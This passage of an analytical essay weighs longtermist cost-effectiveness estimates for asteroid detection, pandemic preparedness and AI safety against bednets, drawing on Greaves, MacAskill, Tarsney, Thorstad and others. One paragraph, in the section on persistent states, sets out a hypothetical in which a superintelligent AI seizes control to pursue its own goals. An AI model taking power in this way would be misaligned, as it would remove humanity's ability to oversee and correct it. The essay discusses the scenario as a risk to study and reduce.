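Earth would have to support ten billion people per century for 800 million years, most of its remaining habitable lifetime, for asteroid detection to break even if humanity never leaves the planet. The case therefore requires either near-certainty of an extremely long future or assigning some probability to space settlement or digital minds. A donor who accepts every figure about asteroids can still reject the conclusion because she expects fewer future lives.

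Near-term benefits do not make asteroid surveys as cost-effective as bednets. Newberry estimates that past surveys cost about $31,600 per expected life saved from asteroids between 1 and 10 km wide, which would kill huge numbers of people without ending humanity. This is about eight times the cost of saving a life with bednets.

The Spaceguard Survey, an opportunity that has now passed, does better on future lives, but its ratio depends on which costs one counts. Greaves and MacAskill use the $71 million spent by 2012 and get 0.05 lives per $100 at N = 10¹⁴, a ratio of 2. Newberry puts the total cost to date at around $600 million, which lowers the ratio to about 0.2. The smaller sum may be fairer here, because by 2012 the survey had already tracked the 10 km asteroids over 99% of the sky.

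Other published inputs make asteroid defence look far better. Greaves and colleagues cite a 2007 estimate by Jason Matheny that a $20 billion deflection system could halve a one-in-a-million risk of an extinction-level impact. At N = 10¹⁴, that is $400 per life, a tenth of the figure for bednets. The reduction in risk per dollar is about 9,000 times what Greaves and MacAskill assume. Matheny's starting risk is 150 times higher than their chance of an impact, he treats every such impact as causing extinction where they assume 1% do, and his system removes 50% of the danger where they assume 5%. Together these differences make the reduction in risk 150,000 times larger, but his system costs more, so the reduction per dollar is only about 9,000 times larger. So even for asteroids, where the evidence is best, the choice of *r* can determine whether the result is better or worse than bednets.

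Pandemic preparedness breaks even if ten billion people live per century for about 1.25 million years. This is so close to the restricted estimate that fairly small choices about *r*, such as which average to use, decide whether preparedness passes. If 1 in 600,000 is the lower of the two estimates that Greaves and MacAskill combine, a geometric mean of 1 in 22,000 implies that the other is about 1 in 800. Someone who gave the two methods equal credence would use the arithmetic mean, about 1 in 1,600, which would raise the ratio at N = 10¹⁴ from 0.8 to about 10.

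Greaves and MacAskill avoid the ordinary average because the higher estimate would effectively determine its order of magnitude. They accept this effect when they calculate N, where the largest scenario determines the order of magnitude. Avoiding the ordinary average makes their pandemic figure cautious. So does using $250 billion, which is at the top of the range of expected costs and pays for general health measures not designed to prevent extinction. Their result of 0.8 is therefore weak evidence that pandemic work fails on the restricted estimate.

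AI safety work matches the short-term alternative in expected value if there are 25 billion future lives, which is 250 years at ten billion lives per century. The eight billion people alive today are almost a third of that number. The case therefore depends very little on space settlement or millions of years of survival, and reducing N, the number of future lives, from 10²⁴ to 10¹⁴ does not remove its main support.

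That support is *r*, and Greaves and MacAskill acknowledge that there is "no hard quantitative evidence" to guide it. They do have surveys on the size of the risk. The median estimate was 5% both in a survey of 352 leading AI researchers and in one at a conference on global catastrophic risks, which is fifty times the 0.1% figure. But these surveys report opinions about an unprecedented event, and they don't cover what money can achieve. The assumption that $1 billion would avert 1% of catastrophes is Greaves and MacAskill's own judgement. At N = 10¹⁴, the ratio would still be 10 if that assumption were 400 times too optimistic. Without data to constrain the assumption, it is hard to know whether 400 is a comfortable margin.

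### Projections of a shrinking population

Newberry's Earth scenario holds the population at about 11 billion for a million years. A population stays constant only if each generation has just enough children to replace itself, so demographers who project birth rates forward get very different results. In *Very long range global population scenarios to 2300*, Gietel-Basten, Lutz and Scherbov project that the world population will fall to between 2.3 and 2.9 billion by 2200 if women everywhere come to have about 1.5 children on average, as in Europe, and rise to between 33 and 37 billion if they have about 2.5.

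In *With a Whimper*, the economists Geruso and Spears (2023) apply this to longtermism. They follow the United Nations projection to 2100 and then assume that every country converges to the recent American rate of 1.66 children per woman. Fewer than 30 billion more people would ever be born, compared with about 120 billion so far. Annual births would fall from around 140 million in 2022 to 20 million by 2350. The exact rate matters little. At 1.8 children per woman, 23% of all human lives would still be in the future, compared with 14% at 1.0.

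The total is so small because the decline compounds. Replacing a generation takes about 2.05 children per woman, so at 1.66 each generation is about 81% as large as the one before. All the generations together add up to 1/(1 − 0.81), or roughly five times the first. With 140 million births a year, a 30-year generation has about 4 billion people, so the total is a little over 20 billion. The published total is higher because fertility takes most of a century to fall that far.

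With 30 billion future lives, the ratio for AI safety is 1.2, which is close to break-even. For pandemics, 30 billion is thousands of times below the break-even point. The ratio of 1.2 is too high, because some of these people will be born within the next 100 years and so count towards the near future. If births average 100 million a year over that period, 20 billion lives remain and the ratio is 0.8.

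Geruso and Spears object to multiplying a carrying capacity by a length of time. Their main example is MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, which multiplies ten billion people by 500 million years to get 5 × 10¹⁶ lives, and they note that Newberry's computations are similar. Such a product shows how many people the planet could hold, but it does not account for whether anyone would choose to "conceive, gestate, and parent so many babies". This criticism of the Earth scenario seems right, and it is stronger for a Solar System with 10¹⁹ inhabitants. It applies less to digital minds, because their numbers need not depend on parents.

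Their own figure holds only if fertility stays low, so it is not an estimate of N either. They say there is "something silly" about following the projection down forever, and they worry that some other disaster could more easily wipe out a population of a few million or a few hundred million. The blogger jefftk (2023), in *Perpetually Declining Population?*, finds their chart of future births especially "wild", though he grants that almost any continuation of it would be.

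It is still unclear how likely the condition is. *Long-term population projections* (2024), the study behind the 30 billion figure, also models futures in which fertility recovers. In *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility*, Geruso and Spears (2026) find that lifetime births per woman have not rebounded where they have fallen to low levels, and conclude that persistent low fertility is likely. *Depopulation and longtermism*, a summary of the published version of their earlier chapter, still presents depopulation as a risk, not a certainty.

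The benefit ratio depends more on the less likely outcomes than on the most likely one. Geruso and Spears cite a projection by the demographers Raftery and Ševčíková that gives a 90% chance of fertility staying below replacement until 2300. If we pessimistically assume that humanity dies out in all of those cases, and that the other 10% lead to Newberry's 10¹⁴ lives on Earth, N is about 10¹³. The ratio is then 0.08 for pandemic preparedness and 400 for AI safety. The ratio for AI safety would fall below 10 only if the chance of the longer future were under about 0.2%.

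## How long an action's effects last

A donor can benefit future people, however many there are, only if the difference she makes now lasts until their time and she can predict whether it will be good or bad. Greaves and MacAskill use the term *washing-out hypothesis* for the idea that the expected difference between our options shrinks so fast as we look further ahead that most of it usually falls in the near future. If this were true of donors' decisions, the benefit ratio would be small even with 10²⁴ future lives.

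Greaves and MacAskill accept the hypothesis for some decisions but deny it for a society with money to spend on any cause. They need only one option with lasting effects to refute it in that case.

### Persistent states

Their method for finding such an option starts from persistent states, which are conditions of the world that we can expect to last an extremely long time once they begin. Suppose the world could soon enter either of two such states, one much better than the other, and we can make the better one more likely. The effect of our action then lasts as long as the states do. We only have to judge that the state will still hold in the year 10,000 and still be the better one, without forecasting the events of that year.

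The main example of a persistent state in "The Case for Strong Longtermism" is human extinction, since the chance of humanity evolving again is minuscule. Survival is also a persistent state if our species can expect a very long future. A project to prevent a near-term catastrophe can therefore affect everything that comes after it.

Greaves and MacAskill's other examples involve artificial superintelligence, meaning AI systems that greatly exceed human abilities in nearly every domain. Such a system might seize control to pursue its own goals. Or an authoritarian government might develop it first, use AI police and soldiers to make rebellion impossible, and eventually hand power to an AI successor with the leader's aims. Software doesn't age and can copy itself exactly, so they think either kind of rule could last as long as civilisation does. The population might still be enormous, so the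 main concern is how well future people live.

The evidence that such rule would last is weaker than the evidence that extinction would. Nobody has observed a ruler with these powers, so the claim rests on reasoning about what software could do. The long-term value of preventing a takeover also depends on how long the resulting freedom lasts. If we prevent a takeover this century and a similar one happens in the next, our action has secured about 100 years of freedom rather than millions.

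### Tarsney's model

In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, Tarsney uses a model to estimate how long an action's effects must persist for the argument to work. A donor can spend $1 million either on health programmes in poor countries or on reducing existential risk, for example through research on new pathogens. Tarsney credits the health programmes with 10,000 years of healthy life (333 lives saved at $3,000 each, with 30 years per life). He sets the start of the far future at 1,000 years from now instead of 100, and assumes the existential-risk option has no benefit before then.

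The calculation has three steps.

1. The money raises the probability that humanity survives the next 1,000 years by some amount *p*.
2. After that, something may happen that makes the donor's success irrelevant. A later catastrophe could destroy humanity anyway. Or, in the world where humanity had died out, another intelligent species could evolve or arrive from elsewhere and take our place. Tarsney calls both kinds "exogenous nullifying events". Let λ be the expected number of them per year.
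3. Until such an event, the donor's success is worth the value of a living civilisation in each year, and this value grows if humanity settles other stars.

Putting the steps together, the expected far-future benefit is

*p* × ∫ (*a* + *b* · *M*(*t*)) · e^(−λ*t*) d*t*,

where the integral runs from the start of the far future until the last stars burn out. Here *a* is the value of one year of civilisation on Earth, *b* is the value of one year around one settled star, and *M*(*t*) is the number of stars settled by time *t*. The factor e^(−λ*t*) is the probability that no nullifying event has happened yet. With one expected event per 1,000 years, it falls to 37% after 1,000 years and to about 0.005% after 10,000.

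Tarsney tries to choose values unfavourable to longtermism. For *p*, he supposes that if humanity spent all its working time for 1,000 years on survival, it could raise its chances of surviving by at least one percentage point. A million dollars buys about 20,000 hours of work out of 10¹⁶, or two trillionths of the total, so *p* is 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. He considers this far too low, because early efforts should achieve more than average. He assumes that Earth supports six billion people, each enjoying one good year per year, and that each settled star supports 300 million more. Settlement starts in 1,000 years and spreads in every direction at a tenth of the speed of light, so the number of settled stars grows with the cube of time until humanity has filled the Milky Way, beyond which stars are much further apart.

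He also runs the model without space settlement. This removes the *M*(*t*) term, and civilisation ends within 500 million years, roughly the earliest that the Sun might make Earth uninhabitable.

Tarsney leaves λ open and calculates the result for a wide range of values. The last two columns show the far-future benefit as a multiple of what the health programmes achieve:

| λ, events per year | Average time between events | With space settlement | Earth only |
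|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 100 years | 0.0000012 | 0.0000012 |
| 10⁻³ | 1,000 years | 0.00034 | 0.000012 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 10,000 years | 3.3 | 0.00012 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 100,000 years | 33,000 | 0.0012 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 1 million years | 47 million | 0.012 |
| 10⁻⁸ | 100 million years | 450 billion | 1.2 |

With settlement, the far-future option has the higher expected value if λ is below about 0.000135 a year, or one event in 7,400 years. While humanity is still spreading through the galaxy, value grows with *t*³, and the integral of *t*³e^(−λ*t*) is 6/λ⁴, so halving λ multiplies the benefit by 16. Errors in *p* therefore have a much smaller proportional effect on the threshold. If *p* were 10,000 times higher, the threshold would rise only tenfold.

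If humanity stays on Earth, the threshold drops to 0.000000012 a year, or about one event every 83 million years. Tarsney calls this extremely demanding and notes that the yearly chance of another intelligent species evolving there might exceed it. Even if nothing ever nullified the donor's success, 500 million years on Earth would make the far-future option only six times as good as the health programmes.

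These results depend heavily on his low value of *p*. Greaves and MacAskill's estimates of risk reduction, scaled up from $100 to $1 million, run from about a seventh of his figure to 500,000 times as much. They concern the coming century, so the table below starts the far future after 100 years, with settlement still beginning in 1,000. It shows the highest λ at which each kind of work beats Tarsney's health programmes:

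| Work | Risk reduction per $1 million | Threshold with settlement | Threshold on Earth alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroid detection | 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.00008 | none |
| Pandemic preparedness | 2 × 10⁻¹² | 0.0004 | 0.0000012 |
| AI safety | 10⁻⁸ | 0.006 | 0.006 |

If humanity stays on Earth, asteroid detection has lower expected value than the short-term alternative even if λ is zero. AI safety work has higher expected value than that alternative as long as nullifying events happen less often than about once every 170 years. Allowing for space settlement doesn't change this threshold, because at that rate a nullifying event would almost certainly come before settlement began. So the assumption that $1 billion averts 1% of AI catastrophes, for which there is no hard evidence, matters as much here as it did for the number of future lives. If it is roughly right, AI safety work doesn't need effects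 that last for millions of years to do better than the short-term alternative.

Realistic values of λ are hard to determine. The most pessimistic academic estimate that Tarsney knows of is Martin Rees's 50% chance that humanity won't survive the century. That comes to about 0.007 a year, a rate at which all three kinds of work lose the comparison. Tarsney is fairly confident that the far-future rate will be below 0.01 but sees no clear reason to rule out 10⁻²⁰. The range is so wide partly because replacements for humanity count as nullifying events, and the estimates he cites of how often civilisations arise in the universe span more than 200 orders of magnitude. He also keeps λ constant, although the danger could fall over time, and whether it does greatly affects the value of survival.

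The rate, λ, also differs between kinds of intervention. A reform stops making a difference once someone repeals the law, or once others would have passed it anyway, perhaps 50 years later. Tarsney thinks λ may be significantly higher for improvements to institutions or values than for survival. That gives donors who care about the far future a reason to prefer work on existential risk.

### Uncertainty about the rate

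Expected value is an average of the results at each possible value of λ, so using a single value gives the wrong answer when we don't know the true one. Suppose humanity will settle space, and we are 99.9% confident that λ is one in 1,000 but give a 0.1% chance to one in a million. If λ is one in a million, the far-future option does 47 million times as much good as the health programmes, so that 0.1% chance alone makes its expected value about 47,000 times theirs. Using the average λ, which is still about one in 1,000, would put it at only 0.00034 times theirs.

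Tarsney repeats this with several uncertain inputs at once. He picks credences that he thinks nobody could reasonably go below:

- a 1 in 1,000 chance that humanity settles space;
- given settlement, a 1 in 1,000 chance that λ is at most one in a million;
- given settlement, a 1 in 100 chance of travel at 80% of the speed of light;
- given settlement, a one-in-a-million chance that civilisations capture nearly all the energy of their stars to run digital minds, which could support 10²⁵ lives per star.

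Tarsney assigns the remaining probability to the Earth-only model with λ at one in 1,000, or to his original values for speed and population. With only the chance of settlement included, the far-future option's expected value is 0.000012 times the benchmark. Adding the chance of a low λ raises it to 47 times the benchmark, and including all four chances raises it to 160 billion times. Tarsney concludes that the expected-value case for longtermism is robust to doubts about how long effects last.

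But these advantages come from very improbable outcomes. In the version with a multiple of 47, settlement and a low λ have a joint probability of one in a million, and the donor's money has a 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ probability of preventing extinction. Nearly all of the option's advantage therefore comes from an outcome with a probability of about 2 × 10⁻²⁰. In the version with all four assumptions, that probability is about 2 × 10⁻²⁶, because nearly all of the benefit also depends on digital minds, while fast travel adds very little.

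Tarsney suggests a way to measure how much a ranking of options depends on extreme outcomes. One orders each option's possible outcomes from worst to best, cuts both ends up to some small probability, and recalculates. The more one has to cut before the ranking changes, the less it depends on extreme outcomes. He thinks that for some plausible outlooks, ignoring a probability of 10⁻¹⁸ or less could be enough to change the ranking. For someone who expects settlement, stability and large populations, and who thinks *p* is about 10⁻⁷, it might take 10⁻⁸ or more. His model does not settle whether a donor should act on such probabilities at all, which is a question about how to choose under risk.

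The minimum credences can also be disputed. One reviewer of Tarsney's paper suggested a probability as low as 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ for fast travel and star-sized computers. Tarsney finds this overconfident but admits he can't show this from the evidence. Using the reviewer's figure would remove those two assumptions from the calculation, but the multiple of 47 doesn't depend on either.

The case for AI safety spending depends much less on any of this, if Greaves and MacAskill's estimate is right. The spending beats the benchmark for any λ below 0.006 even if humanity stays on Earth, so the main small probability the case still depends on is the 1 in 100 million chance that $1 million averts the catastrophe.

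### Thorstad's limits on scope

Thorstad doubts that people often have options with large and lasting expected effects. He discusses three factors that make such options rare, which he calls rapid diminution, washing out and option unawareness.

Rapid diminution means that the probabilities of long-term effects fall so quickly as the effects get larger that the largest ones add almost nothing to the expected value. Thorstad illustrates this with a normal distribution centred on zero, with a standard deviation equal to the value of ten lives. The probability of a benefit worth more than 50 lives is then below one in a million, and astronomical benefits do not noticeably affect the expected value.

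His evidence comes from persistence studies, the branch of social science that looks for historical events with lasting effects. Half a century after American bombing devastated parts of Japan and Vietnam, researchers found no statistically significant differences in population, poverty or consumption between the areas hit hardest and those hit least. Hiroshima and Nagasaki had regained their pre-war populations by the mid-1950s.

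Researchers have reported some lasting effects. The introduction of the plough may have shaped the division of labour between men and women, and the African slave trade may have lowered trust and incomes in the regions it hit hardest. Another study traces certain personality traits in Western countries to the Catholic Church. Thorstad replies that there are few such findings and that many of them are controversial. He adds that most of these events also had short-term effects of comparable importance. The slave trade, for example, killed and enslaved millions of people at the time.

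This is good evidence against assuming that big events have big lasting effects, though the population figures for the two cities are weaker evidence than they seem. A city set back ten years would also pass its old population eventually, even if it never caught up with its former growth path. The comparison between heavily and lightly bombed areas is more informative.

Persistence studies also provide little evidence about extinction, because they cover societies that survived a shock and recovered, which is impossible after extinction. They therefore count most heavily against attempts to improve the far future through institutions, culture or growth, for which Tarsney also expects a high λ.

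### Effects that cancel

Thorstad uses "washing out" in a narrower sense than Greaves and MacAskill. He means that an option's possible good and bad effects largely cancel when we take the average. For example, a driver might crash into the future founder of a world government or into her main opponent. Thorstad argues that if we know nothing about an option's long-term value, we should treat good and bad effects of each size as equally likely, and that weak evidence should change these probabilities only a little.

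He thinks our evidence is usually weak. The few studies of forecasts over 20 to 30 years have mixed results, and he knows of none that test forecasts over centuries outside narrow scientific fields. Very few professional forecasters are willing to make such predictions. Value is also harder to predict than a single quantity, because it depends on population, health, education and much else. Even with hindsight, it is hard to say whether the Roman sack of Carthage made the world better or worse.

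A formula that Thorstad takes from the economists Gabaix and Laibson shows how this works. Suppose that before any forecast, the true value of an option has a normal distribution around zero with variance σ², and that the forecast equals the true value plus an error with variance τ². The best estimate is then the forecast multiplied by

1 / (1 + τ²/σ²).

If the typical error is 100 times the typical true value, we should divide the forecast by about 10,000. A forecast of one million lives saved becomes an estimate of about 100.

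How much to discount a forecast depends on σ, though, which reflects how large we thought long-term effects could be before seeing the forecast. Someone who starts with a standard deviation of ten lives has almost ruled out preventing extinction before looking at any evidence. Thorstad doesn't claim that a normal distribution is always right, and it seems a poor fit for an option that will almost certainly achieve nothing but has a very small chance of saving everyone.

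Expected harm would also have to cancel nearly all of the expected benefit to reverse a large ratio. On Greaves and MacAskill's figures, AI safety work is 4,000 times as good as bednets if there are 10¹⁴ future lives. To reduce that to ten times, the expected harm from such work would have to cancel 99.75% of its expected benefit. They think it overly pessimistic to insist that AI safety research is as likely to backfire as to succeed.

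Thorstad does give examples of backfiring. Effective altruists, members of a movement to do as much good as possible with its resources, put at least $30 million into the AI company OpenAI in the hope of making the industry safer. He suggests that they may have helped to pay for dangerous systems, and notes that longtermists lost their seats on its board after a dispute in late 2023. He also cites lobbying for limits on chip exports to China, which may have worsened relations between the two strongest powers. These cases show that well-meant work can do harm on the same scale as the good it aims at, but they are too few to establish how close the balance of good and harm is to zero.

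Tarsney raises a different kind of cancellation. Humanity might survive for millions of years but drift between good and terrible conditions, so that the value of its survival doesn't last. The expected value would be close to zero only if the good and bad periods matched almost exactly, which he considers an unlikely coincidence. He still thinks the worry deserves investigation.

### Options nobody has noticed

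Option unawareness limits what a person can reasonably choose between. In Thorstad's example, attackers chase you into a dead end, and you could escape by breaking a pipe that would spray them with steam. If the idea never occurs to you, it seems wrong to say that you chose badly by turning left or right. Similarly, treating 17 particular children for blindness, each on a particular day, might greatly improve the course of history. A donor with $5,000 who knows only the half-dozen leading charities for childhood blindness can't choose that option. The fewer options she knows of, the less likely one of them is to be swamping.

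This limits longtermism in decisions with a fixed purpose, such as choosing among charities for the blind. It is a weaker objection to Greaves and MacAskill's argument, which concerns money that can go to any cause and needs only one suitable option. A donor who has heard of asteroid detection or AI safety already knows of a candidate. Thorstad answers that critics doubt both the risks and the proposed remedies, but those doubts are about how good the options are and have little to do with whether donors know of them.

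### The exception for asteroids

Thorstad concedes that the Space Guard Survey may escape all three factors. Extinction has lasting effects. Scientists have records of past impacts and computer models of the damage, and astronomy is one of the few fields with a good record of very long forecasts. To know whether preventing extinction is good, we only have to judge whether humanity's continued existence is good. Congress also knew of a workable project at a reasonable cost.

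On his lowest population figure, the survey's corrected cost is about $42,000 per future life, but this still assumes that advance warning always saves us. In a footnote, he considers a 1-in-1,000 chance that it would, which raises the corrected cost to $42 million. If warning instead removes 5% of the danger, as Greaves and MacAskill assume, the survey matches bednets at about 2 × 10¹⁵ future lives. So his concession about persistence and evidence holds up, but on their assumption the survey was a swamping option only if we expect more future lives than that.

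The concession also matters for donors now, because anyone with unrestricted money can still give to asteroid detection. If the remaining detection work is good enough, strong longtermism would hold for all such donors, however rare swamping options are elsewhere. That depends on N, since the work beats bednets only if N is above about 8 × 10¹⁶ future lives.

Thorstad denies that work on engineered pandemics and AI avoids this problem so easily. If the risks are high, another catastrophe is likely to follow the one we prevent, and if they are low, it is hard to find a catastrophe to prevent. Biotechnology and AI are also large, rich industries that even wealthy philanthropists may struggle to influence. That difficulty is a reason to lower *p*, but AI safety would have a higher expected value than bednets even if *p* were 400 times lower and there were only 10¹⁴ future lives.

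### Research and saving

Greaves and MacAskill argue that even if, on present evidence, no direct attempt to improve the far future beats bednets, a society could still pay for research into which attempts would work, or save its money until a better opportunity appears. They say that to defeat the argument, a critic would have to show that every current option has a negligible effect on the far future's expected value. The critic would also have to be nearly certain that no better option will arise or be discovered.

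Research is most useful when we know least about an action's effects. A project might be equally likely to save a million future lives or to lose a million, giving it an expected value of zero. Suppose a study predicts the outcome correctly 60% of the time. If a funder goes ahead only when the study is favourable, which happens half the time, the expected gain is 0.5 × (0.6 − 0.4) × 1,000,000 = 100,000 lives. Thorstad's cancelling effects therefore make research more valuable, provided that a study can do better than chance.

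That condition is hard to meet if forecasting is as weak as Thorstad thinks. Researchers can't wait 1,000 years to check their conclusions, so the lack of feedback that makes direct work uncertain also makes research about it uncertain. Research also can't help if long-lasting effects are out of reach. Thorstad says that the value of research depends on how likely it is to identify good options and how good they are. He allows that it may cure shallow unawareness, the kind that a few hours of reading would remove, but he is concerned with deeper forms. Later funders also have to act on the findings. Greaves and MacAskill assume that funders would do so, and that further information would very probably reveal a much better option. A critic who doubts that any such option exists has no reason to accept the second assumption.

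Saving is less exposed to these problems, because the effects of the spending don't have to last. A fund that buys medicine in 101 years benefits people in the far future directly, so only the fund itself has to last. Greaves and MacAskill consider a 2% yearly risk that the fund fails or that a later government misuses it. That is far above the thresholds in Tarsney's model, but investment returns can outweigh it. At a real return of 5%, $100 grows to an expected $1,740 after a century, allowing for the risk. If saving a life still cost the same, the fund would do about 17 times as much good as bednets today, giving a benefit ratio of about 17 without any influence over extinction or AI.

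However, the cost of saving a life may rise. If poor countries grow rich and malaria disappears, the cheapest ways to save lives will disappear too, and if the cost rises more than 17-fold, spending now is better than waiting. The money could stay in the fund until some other opportunity appears, but the fund's value would again depend on whether one does.

The history of long-lived funds gives more reason for optimism about survival than about growth. The Permanent School Fund in Texas dates from 1854, and with a 2% yearly risk of failure it would have had only a one-in-thirty chance of lasting until today. To Greaves and MacAskill, this suggests that 2% is too pessimistic, since they don't know of many similar funds that failed. But failed funds are easier to forget, so there may have been more than they know of. They also mention Benjamin Franklin, who in 1790 set aside £1,000 each for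 Boston and Philadelphia, three-quarters to be released after 100 years and the rest after 200. At 7% a year, the historical real return they cite for risky investments, the final quarter would have grown to almost £190 million per city in 1790 money, but by 1990 Boston's fund held almost $5 million and Philadelphia's $2.3 million.

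## Extinction risk in later centuries

Preventing extinction this century does nothing for people in the year 10,000 if humanity dies out in 2300 anyway. In Tarsney's model, a later catastrophe is one of several events that could cancel a donor's success. Thorstad (2023) bases a separate objection on this possibility, arguing in *High risk, low reward* that people who think extinction risk is high should, on most assumptions, place a lower value on reducing it. This counterintuitive result follows from a short calculation.

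### Constant risk

Suppose that each century humanity survives is worth *v*, that every century carries the same risk *r* of extinction, and that nothing of value happens after extinction. The chance of surviving the first *i* centuries is (1 − *r*)^*i*, so the future is worth

*v* × [(1 − *r*) + (1 − *r*)² + (1 − *r*)³ + …] = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*.

At a risk of 20%, the future is worth only four centuries. At 0.1%, it is worth 999.

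Now suppose we cut this century's risk by a fraction *f*, from *r* to (1 − *f*)*r*, and leave later risks alone. The chance of surviving this century rises by *fr*. Surviving is worth *v* for this century plus *v*(1 − *r*)/*r* for the later ones, or *v*/*r* in total. The gain is therefore

*fr* × *v*/*r* = *fv*.

The gain does not depend on the level of risk, *r*. If *r* is 20%, removing all of this century's risk (*f* = 1) raises the value of the future from 4*v* to 5*v*, a gain of one century's value. Halving this century's risk gains half as much, whether the risk falls from 20% to 10% or from 2% to 1%.

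The risk cancels because it appears twice. A high risk this century means there is more danger to remove, but a high risk in later centuries means there is less to protect. If we write *r*₁ for this century's risk and keep *r* for the later ones, the gain is

*f* × (*r*₁/*r*) × *v*.

Pessimism about this century alone makes work to reduce extinction risk more valuable, while pessimism about later centuries makes it less valuable. Being equally pessimistic about every century therefore doesn't strengthen the case for the work.

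She can also end up worse off. If a programme removes a fixed amount of risk, such as 0.1 percentage points, the gain is 0.005*v* at a constant risk of 20% and 0.5*v* at 0.2%. Growth in the value of later centuries has a similar effect, because a high risk makes it unlikely that humanity will reach the best ones. Thorstad calculates the gain from a 10% cut in this century's risk under several growth patterns:

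| Value of later centuries | Risk 20% | Risk 2% | Risk 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.1*v* | 0.1*v* | 0.1*v* |
| Grows in proportion to time | 0.5*v* | 5*v* | 50*v* |
| Grows with the square of time | 4.5*v* | 495*v* | 49,950*v* |
| Grows with the cube of time | 60.5*v* | 73,505*v* | 75 million *v* |

Lowering the risk in every future century doesn't help the pessimist much either. If each century has the same value *v* and a 20% risk of extinction, permanently cutting that risk by a tenth gains about 0.56*v*, and cutting it by nine tenths gains 45*v*.

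### Three corrections to published estimates

Thorstad applies this reasoning to well-known estimates in a companion paper published in *Ethics* in 2024. In the working-paper version, *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023), Thorstad argues that these estimates rest on confusing the risk in one period with the risk over all time, ignoring background risk, and neglecting how populations change.

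His example of the first mistake comes from Nick Bostrom, who imagined a billion people living on Earth for another billion years, which makes 10¹⁶ future lives. Bostrom concluded in 2013 that lowering existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point, or 10⁻⁸, is worth at least 100 million lives. This is correct if 10⁻⁸ is the reduction in *cumulative* risk, the chance that humanity dies out at any point in the billion years. But if the risk is the same every century, it can be no more than about two in a million per century for humanity to have even a 10⁻⁸ chance of lasting that long. Many longtermists put this century's risk at 15–20%, so Thorstad says that Bostrom's small reduction in cumulative risk may require a 100,000-fold reduction in the risk per century.

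That depends on the risk being constant. If humanity had a 50% chance of lasting the full billion years once it got through this century, lowering this century's risk by 2 × 10⁻⁸ would be enough, even with no effect on any later century. Bostrom's calculation treats survival through the later centuries as certain. If the risk is 20% in each of them, lowering this century's risk by 10⁻⁸ saves 50 lives, one two-millionth of Bostrom's figure. At a constant 0.1%, it saves 10,000.

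The second correction concerns Millett and Snyder-Beattie's pandemic paper, in which $250 billion removes 1% of the risk and extinction costs 10¹⁶ years of life. But a programme against pandemics leaves other dangers in place. Thorstad adds these to the model, and then also assumes that the programme lowers pandemic risk only in this century. For one of the paper's three ways of estimating pandemic risk, the cost per year of life becomes:

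| Model | Total risk 20% per century | Total risk 1% per century |
|---|---|---|
| As published | $18–50 | $18–50 |
| With background risk | $7,100–20,000 | $18–50 |
| With background risk, and a cut in this century only | $35,000–100,000 | $1,800–5,000 |

His benchmark for global health work is about $100 per year of life. Together, the two corrections raise the programme's cost about 2,000-fold if the total risk is 20% and 100-fold if it is 1%. In both cases, the programme is less cost-effective than the benchmark. At a total risk of 1%, it would still be more cost-effective if pandemics caused at least half of that risk, as the paper's highest estimate implies, but Greaves and MacAskill reject the method behind that estimate.

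For the third correction, Thorstad replaces MacAskill's 5 × 10¹⁶ future lives with the 20 to 30 billion that Geruso and Spears project if fertility stays low, which cuts the number by a factor of about two million. He also considers what happens if humanity does settle space. If settlers take 1,000 years to fill each planet before moving on to a star five light years away, humanity spreads at 0.5% of the speed of light instead of Tarsney's 10%. The far-future option in Tarsney's model then has the higher expected value only if extinction risk is below 0.145% per century, compared with 1.34% at Tarsney's speed.

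This correction does not always count against longtermism. If low fertility keeps the future population small, raising the number of births is another way to benefit the far future, and Thorstad notes that it could be orders of magnitude more important than preventing extinction. He adds that digital populations designed to expand might grow to the limit of the available resources even if humans would not.

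The three corrections also overlap, so we can't just multiply their effects. A constant 20% risk leaves about 40 billion expected future lives on Earth, at ten billion per century. Low fertility alone leaves 20 to 30 billion. Both corrections remove nearly everyone who would live beyond the next few centuries, so once we have applied one, adding the other lowers the estimate much less than it would alone.

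### Effects on the benefit ratio

Greaves and MacAskill's estimates of what $100 can achieve let us convert these results into benefit ratios. The table assumes constant risk and ten billion lives per century on Earth:

| Risk per century | Expected future lives | AI safety | Pandemic preparedness | Highest possible ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 × 10¹⁰ | 1.6 | 0.0003 | 4 |
| 1% | 10¹² | 40 | 0.008 | 99 |
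| 0.1% | 10¹³ | 400 | 0.08 | 999 |

The last column gives a limit that applies however cheap extinction prevention becomes. Preventing extinction this century also saves this century's people. In the constant-risk model, the far-future benefit is (1 − *r*)/*r* times this near-future benefit, or 4 times at a risk of 20%. If the work became cheap enough to beat bednets on near-future benefits alone, it would replace them as the near-future benchmark, and the ratio would stay at 4. That ratio is a weak basis for strong longtermism, because with *n* = 4 and a 90% threshold for near-best, the proof guarantees only 65% of the highest harmless far-future benefit.

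A donor who accepts a constant 20% risk might therefore have excellent reasons to fund efforts to prevent extinction, but a large share of those reasons would concern people alive this century. Thorstad grants that some of this work may be cheap enough to justify by its benefits to people alive today, and says that his argument does little to challenge it.

High constant risk limits the ratio much less if later centuries are far more populous than this one. Thorstad's recalculation still gives 4 × 10¹⁹ expected future lives for a settled Solar System at a risk of 20% per century. As a concession to longtermists, he assumes that the full population is there from the start. If filling the Solar System took ten centuries, the total would still be about 4 × 10¹⁸. If it took a hundred centuries, the total would fall to 8 billion, because humanity would have only a 2 in 10 billion chance of lasting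 that long. So someone who thinks the risk is high can still expect an enormous future if she thinks the growth will come soon. Bentham's Bulldog (2025) uses this as a fallback argument in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, suggesting that a short-lived civilisation with many happy digital minds could still create immense value.

### The time of perils

Most longtermists who think current risk is high don't expect it to stay high. The *time of perils* hypothesis is the claim that the risk will become very low if humanity survives the present period. Thorstad traces it to the astronomer Carl Sagan, who thought that civilisations develop technology that could destroy them before they learn to control it. Toby Ord, who puts the risk of existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six, defends a similar view.

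Suppose the risk is *r* for *M* centuries, including this one, and *s* afterwards. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction *f* then gains

*fv*[1 − (1 − *r*)^*M*] + *fr*(1 − *r*)^(*M* − 1) × *v*(1 − *s*)/*s*.

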